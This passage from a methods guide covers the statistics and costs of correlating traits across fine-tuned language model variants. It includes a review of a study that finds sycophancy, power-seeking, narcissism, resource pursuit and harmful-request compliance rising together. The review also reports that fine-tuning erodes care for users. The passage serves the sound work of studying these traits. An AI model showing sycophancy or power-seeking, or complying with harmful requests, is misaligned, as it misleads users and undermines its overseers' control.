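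The expression in square brackets is the variance inflation, and N divided by it is the effective number of variants. For 20 recipes with four seeds each and both ICCs at 0.8, the inflation is 1 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92, so the effective number is 80/2.92, or about 27. If all four variants of each recipe were identical, both ICCs would be 1 and the effective number would be 20. It is 27 here because the small differences between seeds provide some additional information.

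The table gives the effective number for 80 variants grouped in three ways.

| ICC of both traits | 20 groups of 4 | 10 groups of 8 | 4 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71 | 63 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 11 | 4 |

Treating the 80 variants in the first example as independent would suggest that a study has 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.31, when it has that power only for correlations of 0.51 or more. The study would also find a significant correlation between two unrelated traits about a quarter of the time, instead of 5% of the time.

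Afyouni and colleagues found such false positives in brain scans, where each measurement resembles the ones just before and after it. They correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. No real relationship was possible, so about six regions should have been significant by chance. The ordinary test found 40 significant regions, while a test that allowed for the resemblance between successive measurements found three.

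Researchers can correct the significance test by using the effective number in place of the number of variants. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* calculates an effective sample size in nearly the same way, as 1 plus the reciprocal of the variance of r, and uses it in the ordinary t test. This formula gives about 28 for the example, so r has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, compared with 0.22 for 80 independent variants.

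Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an inflation formula of the same form for regressions in economics. They note that there is no inflation if either within-group correlation is zero, even if the other is strong. If sycophancy has an ICC of 0.8 but power-seeking has an ICC of only 0.1, the 80 variants are worth about 65 independent ones.

Even a weak resemblance within groups can make standard errors much larger when the groups are large. Cameron and Miller describe a study of the earnings of 18,946 people that used characteristics of their states as predictors. The unexplained part of earnings had a correlation of only 0.032 within states. But there were about 387 people per state, and everyone in a state had the same value for each predictor, so the predictor's ICC was 1. The variance was inflated by a factor of 13.3, which made the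 correct standard errors 3.7 times as large as the ordinary ones. A similar inflation would occur in a study that correlated a trait with base model size, because all variants of a base model are the same size.

The inflation is larger when groups differ in size. In this case, Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 with the average group size minus 1, plus the variance of the group sizes divided by their average. If ten of the 20 recipes had one seed and the other ten had seven, the 80 variants would provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones.

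Some studies have overlapping groups. Each of the 104 variants that Domingues and colleagues made from eight base models and 13 datasets shares its base model with 12 others and its dataset with seven. Suppose that, for each of two traits, base models account for 40% of the variance and datasets for another 40%. The inflation is then 1 + 12 × 0.4² + 7 × 0.4² = 4.04, and the 104 variants are worth about 26. (The percentages are invented.)

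### Averaging, modelling and resampling

The simplest remedy is to average the variants in each group and correlate the averages. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) did this for eleven small Pythia base models, averaging the strength of subliminal learning in each over five recipes for the teacher and three training seeds for the student. Base models whose teachers chose more predictable first numbers showed stronger subliminal learning, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between unpredictability and strength. The sample size for this correlation is 11, although the averages come from 165 combinations of base model, recipe and seed. Eleven models are enough to show that a correlation exists, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to −0.94.

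Averaging the variants of each recipe suits claims about recipes because it reduces the effect of random variation between runs. It also makes the significance test valid without estimating the ICC. However, it discards the differences between variants of the same recipe, which matter for claims about variants.

A multilevel model keeps both kinds of information. Linguists use one because languages in the same family resemble each other. *Computational Typology* (2025) divides each characteristic of a language into a part shared by the whole family and a part specific to the language, then estimates one correlation between the family parts and another between the language parts. In its analysis of how word endings relate to prepositions and similar words, the data overwhelmingly favoured this model over one that treated the languages as independent.

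The same method can split a trait score into a part due to the recipe and a part due to the individual run. The correlation between two traits' recipe parts shows whether datasets that produce one trait tend to produce the other. The correlation between their run parts shows whether a run that is more sycophantic than others on the same data is also more power-seeking. This second correlation could be good evidence of a link inside the model, since the data are identical. But differences between runs are often small, so measurement noise may make up most of them, and any error that affects both of a variant's scores would distort the correlation.

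Cameron and Miller caution that multilevel models give valid results only if they describe the resemblance within groups correctly. They recommend standard errors calculated from the groups, which don't need such a description but do need many groups. With too few groups, these standard errors are too small. There is no clear rule for how many is too few, and the limit can be anywhere from 20 to 50 groups even when the groups are equal in size. Twenty recipes are therefore borderline, and four base models are far too few.

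Researchers who use a bootstrap should resample whole groups. For the 20 recipes, that means drawing recipes and keeping all four variants of each one drawn. Drawing the 80 variants individually would treat the four runs of each recipe as unrelated and give an interval that is too narrow. Reveron-Fonseca resampled training seeds for the same reason, since an agent tested on 64 maps is still one agent. The method also needs a reasonable number of groups. With only four base models, it is better to report r for each one and show how the combined result changes when each is left out.

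### Pooling across base models

Combining variants of different base models can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose a study has 40 variants of each of two base models. Within each base model, sycophancy and power-seeking are uncorrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 5 points. If one base model's variants average 10 points higher on both traits, the correlation across all 80 variants is 0.5. This is because half of the variance in each trait comes from the gap between the base models, and that half is perfectly correlated between the traits.

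Pooling can also reverse a correlation, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If the traits correlate at −0.5 within each base model, the same gap makes the pooled correlation +0.25. If one base model is instead higher on sycophancy and lower on power-seeking, a correlation of +0.5 within each model becomes −0.25 when pooled.

Subtracting each base model's average from its variants' scores removes the gap. This barely affects precision, because each extra base model reduces the information by about one variant's worth. Subtracting the base model's score before fine-tuning is less effective, because it removes only the differences in starting points, and some base models may also change more than others under the same training. Neither adjustment removes the drift within one base model when almost any fine-tuning shifts two traits together.

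Differences in model size can strengthen the correlations between benchmark tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Larger models do better on most tasks, so Kearns fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from model size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

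All the original correlations were statistically significant, even the weakest, at 0.11. But the significance test treats the 4,395 models as independent, and many models on such leaderboards are fine-tuned or merged versions of others. If the effective number of independent models were below about 320, the correlation of 0.11 would no longer be significant.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict performance on eight more realistic tasks. They used 23 models from six families. Some of the raw correlations were very strong, including one of 0.88 between a benchmark about ambiguous pronouns and a task about characters' false beliefs. No correlation remained significant after they controlled for model size, family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks and corrected for multiple tests.

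This doesn't show that the correlations were entirely due to size and family. Gevers and Daelemans point out that the number of models limited their power. The controls use up about nine models' worth of information, which raises the smallest correlation a single test can detect with 80% power from about 0.56 to 0.69, before any correction for multiple tests. Some correlations remained large after the controls. When they predicted results for a family they had left out, adding the common-sense scores to model size and the unrelated benchmarks clearly improved the predictions for two of the eight tasks.

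Whether to control for the base model depends on the question. A developer who receives a variant of unknown origin can use any correlation that helps predict power-seeking, including one that comes from differences between base models. A study for this purpose needs to sample many base models, because they are the main source of information. A researcher who suspects that one trait leads to the other, or that both share a cause inside the model, should compare variants of the same base model.

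### How the spread of the variants changes r

Even when variants are independent and share a base model, the correlation r depends on how much they differ. Suppose that power-seeking rises by 0.3 points on average for each extra point of sycophancy, and that both traits have a standard deviation of 10 points. Differences in sycophancy alone would give power-seeking a standard deviation of 3 points, and unrelated differences alone would give it one of 9.54 points (since 3² + 9.54² = 10²). The correlation is 3/10, or 0.3.

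Now suppose researchers choose recipes that double the standard deviation of sycophancy to 20 points, without changing the slope or the variation in power-seeking that is unrelated to sycophancy. Sycophancy then contributes a standard deviation of 6 points to power-seeking, the total standard deviation of power-seeking is √(6² + 9.54²) = 11.27, and r is 6/11.27, or 0.53. The number of variants needed for 80% power falls from 85 to about 26.

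| Spread of sycophancy | Correlation | Variants for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.16 | 324 |
| Original | 0.30 | 85 |
| Double | 0.53 | 26 |
| Triple | 0.69 | 15 |

The underlying relationship is the same in every row. If a study includes only variants that have passed a safety check, the spread is narrower, and a correlation that would be easy to detect among all variants may be almost undetectable.

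Widening the spread also reduces the effect of measurement noise. If half of the variance in sycophancy scores is measurement error, doubling the standard deviation of the true scores raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. Researchers could widen the spread by varying the proportion of flattering answers in the training data or the length of training.

A study still needs many different recipes. One with 13 seeds of a flattering dataset and 13 seeds of a blunt one has 26 variants and a very wide spread in sycophancy, but only two groups. If the datasets also differ in, say, how often they discuss politics, and that affects power-seeking, the study will find a strong correlation between sycophancy and power-seeking whether or not the two traits are related.

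### From deliberately varied models to ordinary ones

Researchers need far fewer training runs to show that sycophancy is related to another trait if they deliberately make the variants differ more in sycophancy. The resulting correlation doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuned models, but researchers can convert it if both populations have the same slope and the same amount of variation in the other trait that is unrelated to sycophancy. In that case, r/√(1 − r²) is proportional to the standard deviation of sycophancy.

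The models that Hunter and colleagues pushed towards one trait after another imply a correlation of about 0.59 between sycophancy and power-seeking. If sycophancy varied half as much among ordinary variants, the correlation among them would be 0.34, which takes about 65 variants to detect. If it varied a quarter as much, the correlation would be 0.18, which takes about 241. These figures are rough because Hunter and colleagues widened the spread of many traits, not just sycophancy.

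The conversion requires estimating the ordinary spread, which is much easier than estimating a correlation. If the scores are roughly normal, thirty independent variants from everyday fine-tuning are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about a quarter of its value.

The assumption of an unchanged slope is harder to check. When researchers create the spread in sycophancy by training on flattering answers, the slope mostly reflects how that training affects power-seeking. Ordinary variants may differ in sycophancy for other reasons, such as how much friendly conversation their data contained, that may not affect power-seeking. The slope may also change with the level of sycophancy. If only extreme flattery is related to power-seeking, a straight line fitted to the widened set would overstate the relationship among ordinary variants.

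The risk is greatest when researchers widen the range of each trait separately. As with the Ducky variants, the correlation across the whole set can then be negative even if training on either trait increases the other. This correlation depends on how many variants of each kind the researchers made, so it doesn't estimate anything about ordinary fine-tuning.

As a partial check, researchers can plot a small set of ordinary variants on the same chart as the widened set and see whether they fall around the same line. Thirty ordinary variants are too few to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably, but they can show that the line is in the wrong place. If researchers report the slope and the standard deviation of both traits along with r, others can work out what correlation to expect in a population with a different spread.

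## What many variants cost and how to divide the budget

Training 85 variants of a small open model on short datasets and testing each on 24 traits costs roughly $350 at current prices. Training accounts for only about $4 of that. Most of the rest pays for the variants' answers and for the judge that scores them, so shortening the test saves far more than making training cheaper.

### What three studies spent

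Nief and colleagues, who studied the cat-loving teachers and their students, ran about 10,000 experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each experiment took just under an hour on one GPU, the kind of processor that trains and runs language models. This included generating the data, fine-tuning for three passes over 10,000 examples, and collecting 5,000 short answers. They estimate a total of 12,000 GPU-hours, including failed and exploratory runs. At an hour each, 85 variants would take three and a half days on one GPU, and 783 would take about a month.

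In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 8 billion weights to prefer either logical or empathetic answers, then checked how this changed the models' judgments and decisions. Training took 97.9 GPU-hours and evaluation took 294.3, including pilots and failed runs. The training data contained 12,159 pairs of answers, while the main tasks had about 75,000 test inputs. Evaluation took longer partly because the researchers also tested models without this training, giving them personality instructions in the prompt instead.

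Small models are much cheaper. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models with 400 million weights to recognise unsafe prompts. The researchers did at least 200 training runs, with up to 15 seeds for each combination of settings, and paid $88.60 for 109 hours on rented graphics cards. Runs in which the model gave only a verdict averaged 14 minutes, including evaluation. Runs in which it also wrote a one-sentence reason averaged 66 minutes, so the researchers gave those combinations fewer seeds.

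### The price of 29, 85 and 783 variants

Some companies charge for fine-tuning by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, at $1.463 per million tokens of training, $0.30 per million tokens of prompt and $0.807 per million tokens of answer. For Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion weights, the corresponding prices are $4.84, $2.205 and $5.49.

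For example, the recipe that Hunter and colleagues used has 50 training examples and 3,683 test questions covering 24 traits, and it limits answers to 512 tokens. A judge reads each answer twice, once to decide whether it is relevant to the trait and once to rate it.

The calculation below assumes that every question is 100 tokens long, every answer reaches the limit, and the judge's instructions are 300 tokens long. Each variant has its own dataset. The writer and the judge are both Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model that costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. The writer drafts ten versions of each training example, and the researchers keep one.

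| Model and number of variants | Data creation | Training | Sampling answers | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 29 | $10 | $1 | $47 | $60 | $118 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 85 | $30 | $4 | $139 | $174 | $347 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 783 | $275 | $35 | $1,278 | $1,607 | $3,195 |
| Kimi-K2.6, 29 | $10 | $4 | $324 | $60 | $398 |
| Kimi-K2.6, 85 | $30 | $13 | $949 | $174 | $1,166 |
| Kimi-K2.6, 783 | $275 | $116 | $8,742 | $1,607 | $10,740 |

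For both models, evaluation costs more than 80 times as much as training. The fifty training examples total about 31,000 tokens, while the answers to 3,683 questions total almost 1.9 million, and the judge then processes 6.7 million. The test questions add a one-time cost of about $7. These figures exclude staff time.

Judging is the largest cost for the small model, so a different judge could change the total considerably. Thinking Machines charges a tenth of the usual price for cached input to Inkling 2 Small, so putting the judge's fixed instructions at the start of every prompt would reduce the cost of judging by almost 30%.

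Most of the cost comes from measuring 24 traits. A study of two traits with the same number of questions per trait would need about 307 questions, which would cut the cost of 85 variants from $347 to about $60 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from $1,166 to about $136 for Kimi-K2.6. With two traits, 783 small variants, enough to detect a correlation of 0.1, would cost about $550.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

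Reinforcement learning costs more because the model writes new answers during training and the judge scores them. In Hunter and colleagues' version, the model writes eight answers to each of ten questions at every training step, for at most 15 steps, so each variant trains on up to 1,200 answers. Training a Qwen3.5-9B variant this way costs $2.27 instead of about 4 cents. With the full test of 24 traits, 85 variants would cost about $536 instead of $347. With the two-trait test, training would be by far the largest expense.

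These training runs are short. Training could be the largest expense, even with a long test, if the recipe had thousands of steps or made the model work through long tasks before receiving a reward.

Testing larger models that reason before answering also costs more. Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, and Thinking Machines charges $25 per million tokens for its output. With 512-token answers, testing 85 variants would cost about $4,500. But this model always reasons first, and 4,000 tokens of reasoning per answer would bring the total to about $36,000.

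A company that repeated the whole post-training of a frontier model for each variant, rather than adding a small adapter to a finished model, might be able to afford only a handful of variants. No amount of testing can make up for having so few, because a study with ten variants can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.79 or more. The company could instead study many variants of a smaller model, then use its few large runs to test whether a particular kind of training has the same effect at full scale.

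### More recipes or more seeds

A study with a budget of N training runs can test whether two traits are correlated across recipes by training N recipes once each, or fewer recipes with several seeds each. Extra seeds make each recipe's scores more reliable but leave fewer recipes for estimating the correlation.

Let q be the reliability of the score from a single run, the share of its variance that comes from the recipe. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score over R seeds has reliability Rq/[1 + (R − 1)q]. If both traits have the same q and their noise is independent, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by this reliability.

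The number of recipes needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the observed correlation. The study's ability to detect a correlation therefore depends on the number of recipes, N/R, times the square of the observed correlation:

(N/R) × r² × [Rq/(1 + (R − 1)q)]²

For fixed N, r and q, this is largest when

R = (1 − q)/q

If q is 0.5, the best number of seeds is one. If q is higher, the formula gives less than one, so one seed is still best. If q is 0.2, four seeds are best. The table shows how many training runs it takes to detect a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% power.

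| Reliability of a single run | One seed per recipe | Two seeds | Four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 134 | 218 | 388 |
| 0.5 | 347 | 388 | 536 |
| 0.3 | 967 | 816 | 868 |
| 0.2 | 2,179 | 1,566 | 1,388 |

A study can't train a fraction of a seed, so using two seeds instead of one reduces the number of runs only when the reliability q is below about 0.41. The saving is small just below that threshold. At q = 0.3 it is 16%, and the study still needs over 800 runs. With scores that noisy, it is usually better to find the source of the noise than to average over more seeds.

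If only one of the traits is noisy, one seed is always best. The observed correlation is then the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability instead of the reliability itself, so the quantity to maximise is N × r² × q/[1 + (R − 1)q], which falls with each additional seed.

The rule assumes that chance events in training affect the two traits independently. If they don't, researchers have to measure each trait in a separate run with a different seed, which doubles the number of runs.

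Even when a claim is about individual variants rather than recipes, a variant from a new recipe is more useful than another seed of an existing one.

### More questions or more variants

The same trade-off applies to test questions. Each variant has a fixed cost, F, for its data and training. Let c be the cost of asking one more question about each trait, including judging the answers. With n questions per trait, a variant costs F + cn.

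Let k be the number of questions that gives a reliability of 0.5, so that n questions give n/(n + k). If both traits are equally noisy, the best value for money comes from

n = ½ × [k + √(k² + 8kF/c)]

If testing were the only cost, this would reduce to n = k, which gives a reliability of 0.5. The more each variant costs to make, the more thoroughly it is worth testing, so a study of two equally noisy traits should never plan for a reliability below 0.5.

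In the earlier example, variants misbehave 20% of the time and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single response has an error variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the true variance is 0.0025, so k is 0.16 / 0.0025 = 64. For Qwen3.5-9B, data and training (F) cost about $0.40 per variant. Each question costs about $0.001, so one question on each trait costs about $0.002. The formula gives 194 questions per trait. With reinforcement learning, F rises to about $2.63 and the formula gives 443 questions per trait.

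The table shows the cost of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% power.

| Questions per trait | Reliability | Variants | Cost with fine-tuning on examples | Cost with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 233 | $139 | $658 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 150 | $119 | $454 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 116 | $139 | $397 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 97 | $232 | $449 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, asking anywhere from 100 to 400 questions keeps the cost within about 17% of the minimum. Asking 1,000 nearly doubles the cost. Asking only 100 is a more serious mistake when each variant needs reinforcement learning.

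The best test is shorter when a study measures more traits. With 24 traits, adding one question per trait requires 24 more answers, and the best length in this example falls to about 88 questions per trait. Hunter and colleagues averaged 153, which is a reasonable compromise for variants made in several ways.

Researchers can estimate k from a pilot by comparing the error variance of a single response with the true variance across variants. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate, but that is good enough because the minimum is flat. The questions have to differ from one another.

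The formula also gives the best number of seeds per recipe when the data for each recipe are expensive. F is then the cost of a new dataset, c is the cost of one training run with its evaluation, and k is (1 − q)/q. If q is 0.5 and a dataset written by experts costs ten times as much as a run, five seeds per recipe are best, and they halve the cost of the study compared with one seed. When a language model writes the dataset for 35 cents, the dataset's cost hardly affects the choice.

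### Estimating the size of a correlation

These rules maximise the chance of detecting a correlation, but attenuation makes the estimate too close to zero. To estimate the true correlation, researchers also need to know how noisy the scores are, and they can't measure the noise from training with only one seed per recipe.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) addresses the same problem in another setting. Training data attribution methods predict how a model's output would change if it had trained on different data. To test these predictions, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, which correspond to recipes here, and correlate the predicted outputs with the real ones. Retraining on the same subset with a new seed gives a somewhat different output, so researchers commonly average the outputs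 from five seeds per subset.

Vary and colleagues measured the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance between seeds divided by the variance from the choice of subset. A ratio of λ corresponds to a single-run reliability of 1/(1 + λ). With R seeds per subset, noise in the outputs divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R).

| Model | Noise-to-signal ratio | Reliability of a single run | Correlation remaining with one seed | Correlation remaining with five seeds |
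|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, classifying images | 3.43 | 0.23 | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-2, predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.72 | 85% | 96% |
| BERT, matching questions with answers | 0.19 | 0.84 | 92% | 98% |

The image classifier started from random weights, while the two language models started from pretrained ones. Fine-tuned variants also start from a shared model, so their reliability may be closer to that of the language models, where one seed is best for detection. But these ratios describe outputs on individual test items, such as the model's confidence about one image. Averages over hundreds of questions could behave differently.

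Averaging more seeds gradually removes the bias but leaves fewer runs for new subsets. Vary and colleagues show that even if the number of seeds increases at the ideal rate as the budget grows, their bound on the typical error falls only as N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of retrainings. Halving this bound takes eight times as many retrainings.

Their alternative is to keep a small number of seeds and subtract the noise. The method calculates the variance between seeds within each subset, averages it over all subsets, and divides by R, the number of seeds per subset. The result is the noise variance that remains in the subset averages, and the method subtracts it from the variance of those averages before calculating the correlation. For example, if the averages of two seeds have a variance of 20 and the variance between seeds is 16, the noise contributes 8 and the signal 12, so the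 correction raises the correlation by a factor of √(20/12), or 1.29.

Two seeds are enough for the correction, because two runs already differ. The error bound then falls as N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many retrainings. For the image classifier, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds.

Vary and colleagues also used two seeds to reproduce the score that the usual five seeds would give, including its bias. This took two to five times fewer retrainings than averaging five seeds. If the number of subsets stayed the same, using two seeds instead of five would by itself reduce retrainings by a factor of 2.5. The reduction is useful for comparisons with published scores, but it doesn't mean that a trait study can find the true correlation with a fifth of the variants.

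The correction would also be harder to use in a trait study. Vary and colleagues held the predictions fixed and corrected for retraining noise in one variable, but in a trait study both traits are noisy. They also averaged the correlations over up to 2,000 test items and, in most of their experiments, limited the correction to a factor of two. A study of a single pair of traits has only one correlation, so averaging can't offset an unlucky estimate of the noise. Li and Ni found that corrections of this kind can go badly wrong with fewer than a hundred units.

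One compromise is to train most recipes once and a random subset twice. With 100 runs, a study could train 80 recipes, 20 of them twice. If the noise is normally distributed, its variance can be estimated from those 20 pairs with a standard error of about 32%, which gives a rough idea of how much the noise weakens the correlation. If the repeated runs show that noise makes up about 30% of the variance, the study can report a plausible range for the true correlation instead of a single corrected value.

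Vary and colleagues found another bias, which makes a Spearman correlation from a small sample slightly too close to zero on average. They removed it by combining the Spearman correlation with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, and 32 subsets then gave the same accuracy as 96 without the correction. The correction helped this much because averaging over 2,000 test items had already removed most of the random error. In a trait study with a true correlation of 0.3, the bias is about 0.03 with ten variants and 0.003 with 85, which is small compared with the random error.

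### Cheaper designs

Evaluation accounts for most of the cost, so the easiest way to save money is to shorten the answers. If the questions ask for yes or no and researchers read off the probabilities of the two words, the variant writes almost nothing and the study doesn't need a judge. This reduces the cost of evaluating a Qwen3.5-9B variant on the 3,683 questions from $3.68 to about 11 cents. However, a variant's choice between two options may not reliably predict what it writes when it answers freely. Researchers can check this by running both kinds of test on some of the variants.

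Researchers using their own hardware can save time by training adapters in parallel. One small adapter leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused, and all the adapters can share the base model. For *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote software that trains many adapters at once, and made 261 models that predict brain activity in people watching films. A training step for 32 adapters together took 1.08 times as long as a step for one, which is 29.8 times faster than training them in sequence. The saving was smaller for whole training runs because they have longer inputs and larger batches.

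Parallel training would have little effect on the budget for 85 fine-tuned variants, where training costs $4, but it would matter more for long training runs. Ying and colleagues also found that changing the seed, the adapter's rank or the subset of training data produced models with very similar errors, while changing the base model or the part that turns its output into predictions made a larger difference. The variants that are easiest to mass-produce may therefore add the least information.

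Using adapters that other people have published avoids the cost of data and training. In the worked example, this would save only about 10% of the cost of a fine-tuned variant, or about 40% with reinforcement learning. A better reason to use public adapters is that they come from ordinary fine-tuning, which makes them a more realistic population than variants that researchers have deliberately pushed towards a trait. But researchers would have to work out which adapters are independent.

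Researchers can also save by stopping early if the correlation is already clear. They have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end gives a false positive rate of about 8%. One rule from clinical trials keeps the overall rate at 5% by testing at about the 2.9% level both times.

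To detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power, a study using this rule would test after 49 variants and, if necessary, again after 94. If the true correlation is 0.3, the study stops at 49 about 47% of the time and trains 73 variants on average, compared with 85 without the early test. If the true correlation is 0.5, it stops at 49 about 94% of the time. If there is no correlation, it almost always trains all 94. Studies that stop early tend to overestimate the correlation, so this design is better for detecting a correlation than for estimating its size.

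Alderete and colleagues show how to make such commitments credible. They froze each analysis plan before the runs it covered and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. A group with a stopping rule could do the same with the number of variants and the significance level for each test.

If the question is only whether training on trait A changes trait B, a two-group experiment is much cheaper than a correlation study. The researchers train some variants on A and others on neutral data, then compare their average scores on B. Alderete and colleagues give the smallest difference that such a comparison can detect with 80% power:

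smallest difference = 2.80 × σ × √(2/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs in the same group, and n is the number of runs per group. Suppose training on flattering answers raises power-seeking by 10 points, and σ is 5 points. The formula gives four runs per group, but a t test, which is more accurate for such small groups, requires six. The experiment therefore needs 12 runs, compared with 85 for detecting a correlation of 0.3.

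Reducing the variation between runs can save even more. In one of Alderete and colleagues' comparisons, the accuracies of models trained with LoRA at a conventional learning rate (the setting that controls how much each example changes the weights) had a standard deviation of 1.99 points across 15 seeds. At a lower learning rate, which the researchers had chosen using separate data, the standard deviation was 0.65 points. If both groups in a comparison had the lower standard deviation instead of the higher one, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 2.0 points to 0.7. Getting the same improvement by adding seeds would take about nine times as many.

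The comparison group should be variants trained on neutral data, not the untouched base model. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that targeted no particular trait, and in Qwen3.5-9B this still shifted traits about half as much as training on an unrelated trait typically did. Researchers who compared flattery-trained variants with the base model would mistake this general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of flattery.

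As in a correlation study, training on six different flattering datasets is better than training on one with six seeds, because something other than flattery in a single dataset could cause the result.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that training on A leaves B unchanged. Alderete and colleagues use an equivalence test to support this kind of claim. They chose a margin of 2 percentage points before training and call two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Their first comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA gave a difference of 2.06 points and an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so it was inconclusive even with 15 seeds per method. After they tuned both learning rates in the same way, the interval ran from −0.75 to 0.00, well within the margin.

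## What published studies had the power to detect

Several recent studies have calculated correlations across samples of four to about ninety language models. The largest study could reliably detect correlations of about 0.3. Studies of 25 models could detect only correlations above 0.5, and a study of six models could detect only nearly perfect correlations.

### A map of 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues come closest to a full map of which traits go together. They worked with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (from before it was trained as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They strengthened one trait at a time in four ways: a system prompt telling the model to show the trait, eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. They used all four methods on Qwen3.5-9B and three on each of the other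 two models, which made ten combinations of model and method. With 24 traits, that came to 240 runs, each with a single seed.

They discarded 24 fine-tuning runs that barely changed their target trait and added 21 that weakened a trait instead. This left 89 altered versions of Qwen3.5-9B, 75 of its base version and 73 of Nemotron. They then applied factor analysis to each set's scores on 19 of the traits. Factor analysis estimates a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many measured ones. A trait's loading is its correlation with one of these factors.

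Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy rose and fell together, and claims of sentience and the pursuit of resources followed them more loosely.
- Agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals and virtue ethics went together, while punitiveness, spitefulness and neuroticism moved the opposite way.
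- Honesty and humility went with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The factors were nearly the same in all three models. The usual measure of agreement between two sets of loadings is 1 when their patterns are identical, and a score of at least 0.85 conventionally counts as a match. Every factor in every model scored at least 0.92 against the average of the other two models, while 95% of comparisons with shuffled data scored below 0.58.

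This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the base model. It is weaker evidence about whether the pattern depends on the recipes, because all three models trained on the same example answers and one judge scored everything. If the examples of narcissism also happened to be flattering, all three models would learn to link narcissism with sycophancy.

The judge's scoring of individual responses seems sound. A second judge's ratings correlated with the first judge's at 0.69 to 0.95, depending on the trait, and the two judges agreed 98% of the time on whether a response gave any evidence about the trait.

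The drift that affects almost any fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B is a bigger concern. On average, fine-tuning for an unrelated trait raised the model's claims of sentience by 0.72 standard deviations of single-question scores, raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered its care for the user by 0.99. Across the 24 traits, these shifts correlated at 0.88 with the differences between the base version and the assistant, so fine-tuning probably undoes some of the assistant training.

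Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average shift before the factor analysis, which removes the average drift. But runs that moved their own trait further also tended to move the other traits further, so some versions probably drifted more than others, and those differences remain in the data.

The drift also appears inside the models. In an earlier round of the project, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base for 24 traits and measured the direction in which each run shifted the model's internal activity. All 276 pairs of directions had positive similarity, and a component shared by all runs made up about half of each direction's length.

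### How large a correlation these samples could detect

By the formula in an earlier section, the smallest correlation detectable with 80% power is 0.32 for a sample of 73 and 0.29 for a sample of 89. These figures assume that the altered versions are independent, but up to four versions of a model had the same target trait. If the target accounted for half of the variance in each score, the 89 versions of Qwen3.5-9B would provide only as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the smallest detectable correlation would be 0.38.

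Many of the versions were only prompted, not fine-tuned, including 41 of the 89 for Qwen3.5-9B, 22 of the 75 for its base version, and 23 of the 73 for Nemotron. Prompting can be a poor substitute for training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the side effects of putting example answers in the prompt barely resembled those of fine-tuning on examples, with a rank correlation of 0.16. The side effects of system prompts were closer to those of fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.58 across the two models that received them. Leaving out the prompted versions would reduce each sample to about 50 and raise the smallest detectable correlation to between 0.38 and 0.39.

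If a group used only one method on one model, it would have 24 variants and could detect correlations of about 0.55 or more. Hunter and colleagues did something similar when they repeated part of the analysis with only the 14 to 18 variants per model that they had fine-tuned to strengthen a trait. The smallest correlations that samples of this size can detect range from 0.62 to 0.69, and the repeated analysis supported only one or two factors instead of three.

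Most of the study's other results concern how training for one trait affects others, which gives far more data points. For example, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 predict these effects from known correlations between human personality traits. Its predictions correlated at 0.32 with 1,909 measured effects. Those effects aren't independent, because they come from only 83 training runs, each measured on 23 other traits. A correlation of 0.32 would still be significant with 83 independent points, where the threshold is 0.22. But the runs aren't fully independent either, because the three models shared their datasets. The best predictor of side effects in one model was the side effects of the same fine-tuning in the other two, with a correlation of 0.71.

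### Pairs that need a dozen variants and pairs that need hundreds

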